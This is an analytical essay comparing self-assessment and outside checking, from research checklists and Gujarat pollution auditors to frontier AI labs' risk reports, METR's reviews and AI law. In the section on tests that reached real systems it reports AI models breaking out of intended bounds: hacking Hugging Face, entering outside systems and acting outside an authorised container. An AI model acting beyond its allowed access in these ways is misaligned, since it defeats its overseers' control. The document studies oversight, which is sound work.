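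If a review costs $1,400 and one in six supposedly exempt studies needs more oversight, checking every exemption would cost roughly $8,400 for each such study found. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, and it leaves open whether the extra oversight would help anyone. The money is almost certainly better spent elsewhere when the studies are anonymous questionnaires about study habits, but it might be well spent on identifiable interviews about drug use. This favours the revised tool's approach, in which researchers classify routine studies themselves and send anything sensitive to a person.

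A false-negative rate that is tolerable for exempting surveys could be far too high for assessing the misuse of dangerous biology. A wrongly exempted survey can cause serious harm, but mostly to its participants, whereas a published method for making a pathogen more transmissible could harm people anywhere. Misuse is also harder to reduce to factual questions, because a researcher knows whether a study involves prisoners but has to guess what a stranger might do with its results.

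The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) offers the government a related option, an interactive federal tool that would quickly show researchers which regulations apply to their study and could use AI to suggest answers. The main weakness the National Academies list is that unusual or interdisciplinary projects might still need a person to interpret the rules.

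## Controlled trials of checklists and of who pays the assessor

No randomised trial of misuse self-assessment appears to have been published, but researchers have tested two parts of the process in other fields. Trials in animal research tested whether a compulsory form changes anything when nobody checks the answers, and trials on factory pollution tested whether assessors report truthfully when the people they assess choose and pay them. In both fields, an outsider can verify the answers, for example by looking up whether a paper mentions what the mice ate or by measuring the dust coming out of a chimney.

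### A compulsory form without enforcement

Papers on animal experiments often leave out basic facts, such as whether the researchers assigned the animals to groups at random. The ARRIVE guidelines list what these papers should report. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but with little visible effect. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors to complete a checklist would improve compliance with the guidelines.

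They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a very large open-access journal, in the spring of 2015. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had dealt with each item, before their manuscript could advance. If they didn't, the journal sent one reminder and then let the manuscript through anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

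PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper came from, scored each one on 38 items. The main outcome was the share of papers that satisfied every applicable item, which was zero in both groups.

That standard was very demanding, so the individual items are more informative. The only one that improved significantly was the description of the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, which was adequate in 52.1% of papers in the control group and 74.1% in the checklist group. Researchers can easily add these details to a finished paper, but they can't add blinding, which means keeping the people who measure the results unaware of which animals received the treatment. About 19% of papers in each group reported blinding.

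The checklist probably had a small effect overall. Papers in the checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 items, worse on six and the same on three, with an average gain of about 2.5 percentage points. The median paper in the checklist group met 39.5% of the relevant items, compared with 36.8% in the control group, a difference of about one item in 38. Because the trial tested so many items at once, it could reliably detect only large changes in any one of them, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. Hair and colleagues argue that smaller gains would not justify the extra work for authors. The checklist also added three days to the median time papers spent in the editorial office.

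Missing forms don't explain the result, because researchers returned one for 301 of the 332 papers (91%), and those papers looked much like the rest. As with the NeurIPS checklist, nearly everyone completes a compulsory form, but that is weak evidence that they changed anything else. Hair and colleagues didn't examine the completed forms, so researchers may have left items blank, given page numbers for things that weren't there, or believed that a vague sentence was enough.

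### When somebody checks the answers

The Nature journals introduced their own checklist in May 2013, with much more involvement from editors. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (Macleod and colleagues, 2019) compared papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics in other journals. Macleod, who led the study, also worked on the PLOS ONE trial. The main outcome was whether a paper on live animals covered four points: random assignment, blinding, the sample size calculation, and any animals left out of the analysis. Hair and colleagues also reported how many PLOS ONE papers covered all four, although the two studies used different scoring questions.

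| Papers covering all four points | Before the checklist, or without it | After the checklist, or with it |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS ONE (randomised, answers unchecked) | 5 of 340 (1.5%) | 3 of 332 (0.9%) |
| Nature journals (before and after, editors involved) | 0 of 203 | 31 of 189 (16.4%) |
| Other journals, roughly the same periods | 1 of 164 (0.6%) | 1 of 189 (0.5%) |

The rise at the Nature journals is far too large to be due to chance, though well short of the team's 80% target. But a paper could satisfy the checklist by stating that its authors had *not* taken a precaution, and most that satisfied it did so this way. After the change, 63% of the papers addressed blinding, but only 23% reported doing it. Sample size was addressed in 64%, but only 15% reported a calculation.

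Reporting that nobody was blinded helps readers but doesn't improve the experiment. The share of papers that reported using blinding did rise, from 4% to 23%, but authors filled in the form after doing most of their experiments, so much of this rise probably came from people mentioning a precaution they had already taken. Similarly, an enforced question about misuse might lead to many more honest answers long before it led to safer projects.

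The study's design is also weaker than a randomised trial's. Other things may have changed at the Nature journals in 2013, and Macleod and colleagues think editors and peer reviewers probably started paying more attention to reporting at the same time. The comparison papers came from nearly 200 journals, few of them much like *Nature*. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) instead compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a close rival that had no such checklist, and also found better reporting at *Nature*. That makes a general trend among elite journals less likely to explain the improvement, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the editors who backed it.

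A small trial at the medical journal BMJ Open did separate them. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, took 24 manuscripts on clinical trials, all submitted with a completed checklist. For a random half, a researcher compared the checklist with the manuscript on eight important items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. The other half had only ordinary peer review. Before review, the manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average, despite the completed checklists. Afterwards, the checked group averaged 7.01 items and the control group 5.68. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

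The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only 12 manuscripts. The journal also rejected three manuscripts from each group, so Blanco and colleagues assigned these a final score by formula. But this is still the most direct evidence that the checking matters, because both groups had the form and only one had somebody to check it.

Checking took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. PLOS ONE was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals at the time of its trial. At that rate, checking eight items in each paper would take about 7,250 hours a year, or the work of four full-time staff.

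Asking peer reviewers to do the checking is cheaper, but it doesn't seem to work. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials in which journals asked peer reviewers to check whether authors had reported particular items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. The reviewers may have been too busy, or no better at using the guidelines than the authors were. The authors may also have ignored valid points that reviewers raised. Conferences that rely on technical reviewers to notice ethical problems face the same difficulty.

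### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

An outside assessor can also have reasons not to check carefully. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and factories that filed no report could lose their electricity, yet the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

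Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
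3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just under the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell there.

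The picture across all pollutants follows from the study's regression estimates:

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the new system did not merely attract more honest auditors.

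About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

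Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The likely explanation is that the regulator was much more likely to act against large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports apparently changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

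### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. Even with checks, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if the factory chooses who audits it.

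There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at the plants under these rules was gradually falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. The repeat measurements may also have had an effect of their own. When a plant under the old rules had recently been re-measured, its auditor reported more accurately at other plants under those rules. Neither comparison was randomised. There is no similar clue about the random assignment of auditors or the central fund, so a funder or government can't learn from the trial whether changing who pays the assessor would be enough.

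In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software that leaves neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, and describes the changes as part of what the trial tested. Plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. J-PAL gives no figures on whether reports or emissions improved under the statewide scheme, which would show whether the trial's results replicated. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade, for example if the people who repeat the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

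### Assessors who have to make a forecast

A pollution reading can be compared with a true value, but an assessment of misuse is a forecast about what strangers might do, and there may never be a true value to compare it with. Evidence on expert witnesses is closer to this case. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) recounts a study by Murrie and colleagues in which experts scored offenders on two scales that courts use to judge the risk of further crimes. The scores depended on whether the experts believed the prosecution or the defence had hired them, and the effect was stronger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement. Assessments of misuse leave more to judgement than either scale, so they may be even easier to slant.

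Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment had a milder result. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and randomly told each one that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The three groups rated the credibility of the child's statement about equally, but the defence group gave more weight to evidence against it than the victim's group did. Half of the participants had to compare the possible explanations systematically in a table, which made no significant difference to the credibility ratings or the weighting of evidence. This suggests that a more structured form does not reliably prevent bias. The sample was smaller than planned, and no participant's pay or future work depended on pleasing anyone, so a real conflict of interest could well have a larger effect.

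The checks that worked in Gujarat would be hard to copy for forecasts, because assessors often disagree even when they have no obvious reason to bias their answers, as the experts whom Greene and colleagues studied and the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS did. If assessors earned a bonus for matching a second opinion, many honest ones would miss out, including any who noticed a danger that nobody else had thought of. Others would learn to give the answer they expected from a colleague.

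Auditors also file many more reports than most researchers do. In the first year of Gujarat's new rules, the average audit firm had about nine plants. If each plant had a one-in-five chance of a repeat measurement, the firm had an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of at least one. A biologist who signs one attestation a year under the 2026 US policy faces at most a 25% chance of an audit. Similar audit rates can put much less pressure on an individual researcher than on a professional assessor, unless the researcher's penalty is much larger.

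The Gujarat results apply most directly to outside assessors who have an incentive to please a client, such as the evaluators a frontier lab selects to test its models. Researchers who assess their own work have a stronger conflict of interest than the auditors did. Randomly assigning them to other people's projects could remove that conflict, but it would turn the exercise into institutional review.

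Outsiders can check parts of a self-assessment, just as they can measure a chimney's emissions. They can establish whether a laboratory works with a listed pathogen, whether the experiments in its notebooks match those in its proposal, and whether a team restricted access to a model as it promised. Random checks with consequences could keep researchers honest about those facts, even if nobody can say who was right about the forecast of misuse.

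## Risk assessments that frontier AI companies write about their own models

At a frontier lab, employees assess a model that their own company has built, whereas Gujarat's auditors worked for a different company from the factory they inspected. The lab's executives then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to release the model. Labs publish much more about these decisions than biology funders publish about theirs, so it is easier to see what changed after an assessment. But most of this information comes from the companies themselves, and they rarely explain what they would have done without the assessment.

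### How a lab assesses a model

A lab begins by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it thinks a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework of the company that makes the Claude models, has four. A model crosses one if it could:

1. significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
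2. replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new one;
3. plausibly carry out serious sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and it has wide access and some capacity for deception;
4. do the work of all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress.

The weapons thresholds are about misuse. The sabotage threshold applies whether someone steers the model towards sabotage deliberately or by accident. The research threshold exists because much faster progress could quickly bring all the other dangers.

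Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. The pace has therefore doubled if one year brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To apply this definition, Anthropic must estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help and judge whether automation could plausibly have caused the difference.

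Anthropic's own specialists test its models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Anthropic also publishes test results for individual models in documents called system cards.

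OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar systems of capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, has two. A model that reaches the "high" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "critical" threshold also needs them during development. An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders, whose decisions the board can overrule. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and reviews the case for a model's safety before releasing one that has reached them.

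### Who else can read the assessment or object

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. After executives approve the report, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. Approval from the board and the Trust is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rival models posing the same risk anyway.

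Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one hasn't, the model avoids compulsory review, just as a project does when a researcher wrongly answers "no" on a screening form. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

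Labs have also voluntarily invited outside reviewers. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. That same year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models more vulnerable to simulated abuse, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models.

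None of these reviewers can stop a release, but the US government apparently can. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. After Claude Fable 5 launched in the summer, Techzine reported a directive from Washington to block access. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and later restored them. Some American models therefore already go through institutional review, but the government publishes neither its criteria nor its decisions, so outsiders cannot compare them with the companies' own assessments.

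### Stronger biology safeguards in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models could help a novice make a weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it acted as if the model had this ability, although its tests had not shown that it did. It added classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and tightened its security against theft of the model.

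The order of events makes this one of the better cases for an effect. Anthropic's policy would require these safeguards once a model reached the threshold, so the company described its plans for them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The plans included real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. By contrast, researchers wrote most NeurIPS impact statements after their research was over.

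Without the assessment, Anthropic might still have blocked the most obvious questions about weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an agent two months later, under its own framework, so concern about biology was growing across the industry. The threshold probably had more influence on how thorough the protections were and whether they were ready by release day. Nobody has compared labs with and without such thresholds closely enough to settle this.

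The protections were also weaker than they looked, because Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet eight days before the release. Its revised policy no longer required the standard to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and gave the risk from known chemical and biological weapons a worse rating in retrospect. If the gap began no earlier than the classifiers, Anthropic wrote its February 2026 report during it. A conscientious self-assessment can describe a safeguard that isn't fully working. To its credit, Anthropic published the error, which outsiders would have had trouble finding.

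### One model released as Fable and Mythos

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic had already used this arrangement for two earlier versions, so little of it can be credited to the November assessment. A bigger change came in April, when the company limited Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to a very small group of users. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes the general version that followed as limiting users in an unprecedented way.

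The September version offers clearer evidence that test results affected the safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, so it kept the previous version's biology safeguards. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers, accepting that they would block some harmless work. It relaxed one restriction, allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

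Anthropic would probably have restricted hacking even without a formal policy. None of its four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, and a company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals could expect lawsuits and angry governments. OpenAI set a similar restriction in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The testing still mattered, since neither company could have known what to block without measuring what its model could do. The case for the written assessment is weaker, because either company could have made the same decision from the test results without publishing anything.

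Anthropic has also not released at least one capable model, which its *Risk Report* (2026) for August calls Model 2. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it is too dangerous, because it would help competitors too much, or simply because it is a specialised internal tool. Withholding a model could show that risk assessment strongly affects what a company releases, but only if the company explained why it withheld the model.

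### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

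Anthropic does publish some such results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it had published in July, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, whereas the results Anthropic held back concerned cryptography that people depend on. That choice looks like a real judgement about misuse.

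But the companies made that judgement after reporting the weaknesses to the US government and consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the labs to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The published record doesn't show how much of the caution came from the companies and how much from the government.

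Some secrecy was likely even without a formal assessment. Security researchers commonly warn the people responsible for a vulnerable system before publishing an attack, and both companies rely on internet cryptography themselves. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The formal assessment may have contributed most by prompting someone to look for the weaknesses. The companies say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. Without those tests, a customer or a foreign laboratory might have found the weaknesses first.

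According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work produced by the tests and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. A lab that pushes a model to its limits sometimes creates a new danger, which an author assessing how a paper could be misused doesn't normally do.

### Loosened commitments and missing reports

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow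 those recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic may be right about competition, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

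Smaller lapses have also led to easier rules. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Unlike a university that breaks a federal rule, the company could rewrite the rules itself. It extended the interval to six months and reworded the safety-margin requirement, though it also began tracking the testing gaps. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, which is surely true of the three-day delay but less clear for the testing gaps.

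Other reports have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI in effect exempted its own project, as some universities let researchers do with surveys, but no regulation defined the exemption.

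### Tests that reached real systems

Several tests in 2026 caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

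Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low", and it raised the rating to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. That was a reasonable response, but the earlier assessment had not prevented the incidents. A model's written risk report also has to cover the tests themselves. Biology laboratories similarly need approval for dangerous experiments, even if the purpose is safety.

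Outsiders have had limited success in finding out more. Casar (2026), a US congressman, told Anthropic that its answers to his questions were insufficient. The company had not released the logs he asked for or said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Companies may have good reasons to keep logs private, since logs can contain details of the attacks, but Casar had no obvious way to check. At least one outside organisation, METR, has published a brief independent investigation of how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident.

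### What outside reviewers corrected

METR has written the most detailed corrections of a company's risk report. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support the report's conclusion.

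The key question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Anthropic's heading for the table also mentioned abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.

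Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a different answer at first. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five but not to employees whose answers implied a low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

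METR (2026) called the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research.

Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the missing answer. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. METR began its review on March 6, a month after Anthropic had released the model, and finished on April 27, so the review could not have influenced the release. Like an ethics review at NeurIPS, it came late and mostly produced changes to the text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing.

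In the public version of its August report, which METR reviewed next, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

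In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little idea how close the decision was. Auditors in Gujarat also reported many readings just under the limit, though a single figure of 1.97 is not a sign of dishonesty.

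Alongside the review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes two, so a threshold at exactly that figure leaves a lot of room for judgement. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

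Unlike the old Gujarat auditors, METR took no payment from the company it was assessing, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic still controlled what METR could see and publish. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much of the secrecy was necessary.

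### What the law requires

Companies wrote these frameworks before governments required them, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws that followed. Most duties under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

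SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check these assessments. A developer has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it does not have to involve any. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect employees who report certain dangers and require companies to report critical safety incidents. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier lab. The law therefore turns a voluntary statement into something closer to an attestation, but it does not provide for random audits, as the US government has in biology.

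The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets out one way to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work.

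Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The power to test a model matters more than the power to demand a report, because officials who can test it don't have to rely on evidence the developer chose.

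In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. METR's eleven-week study would just about fit into that period.

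| Rule | Who writes the assessment | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Compulsory for a highly capable model whose report is significantly redacted, or if the trust asks |
| SB 53 | The developer | None, but the developer must disclose outside evaluators' role |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test models itself |
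| Amodei's proposal | The developer | Outside testing, evaluators inside labs and power to block training |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of wanting rules that shut out competitors. Anthropic and its largest rivals can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by asking that any rules spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Evaluators inside Anthropic could also contradict the company, which a company seeking only to protect itself would probably prefer to avoid. How freely they could do so would depend largely on who appoints them and whether they could publish their findings.

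### Labs compared with academic researchers

Frontier labs have several advantages over university researchers who fill in forms. They employ specialists in weapons, hacking and model behaviour, and can spend months on an assessment. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, far longer than a typical impact statement. Labs also repeat their assessments every few months as their models change, whereas academics often assess a project only once.

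A lab that keeps a model on its own servers can still tighten a classifier, refuse a customer or suspend access after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas a scientist can't recall a published method. That control makes a mistake in the first assessment less serious, if somebody notices it. It doesn't help once the company has let people download the model or a thief has copied it.

AI companies, however, face much greater commercial pressure than academics. An academic who admits a risk may lose a grant or a paper, while a company that finds its model too dangerous to sell could lose billions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings in 2026, and Axios describes them as trying to reassure both investors about growth and governments about danger. But publicity about danger can also advertise a model's power, so even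 an alarming report may serve the company's interest.

The best argument for letting developers write the assessment is that nobody else knows enough to do it. They have the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who use the systems every day. They can also act quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so an outside study as long as METR's would have taken longer than the ten weeks between them. If every release had to wait for such a study, the company might test less thoroughly beforehand or use its strongest models internally for longer while the public learned even less about them.

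A developer's access and knowledge are reasons for it to supply evidence, but it doesn't need to have the final say on what that evidence means. METR found the flaws in the February survey largely by reading the questions, the answer options and a summary of the follow-ups, and did not need Anthropic's trade secrets to do so. Stanford's panellists could also find risks that applicants had missed, even though they knew the projects less well. Outsiders could check whether a classifier was switched on for the models it was supposed to protect, and such checks might have shortened the eleven-month gap.

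Speed is a more serious difficulty. Outside evaluators based permanently at a lab could work faster because they would not have to start afresh with every model, but they would find it harder to stay independent, since people who share an office for years tend to see things the same way. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.
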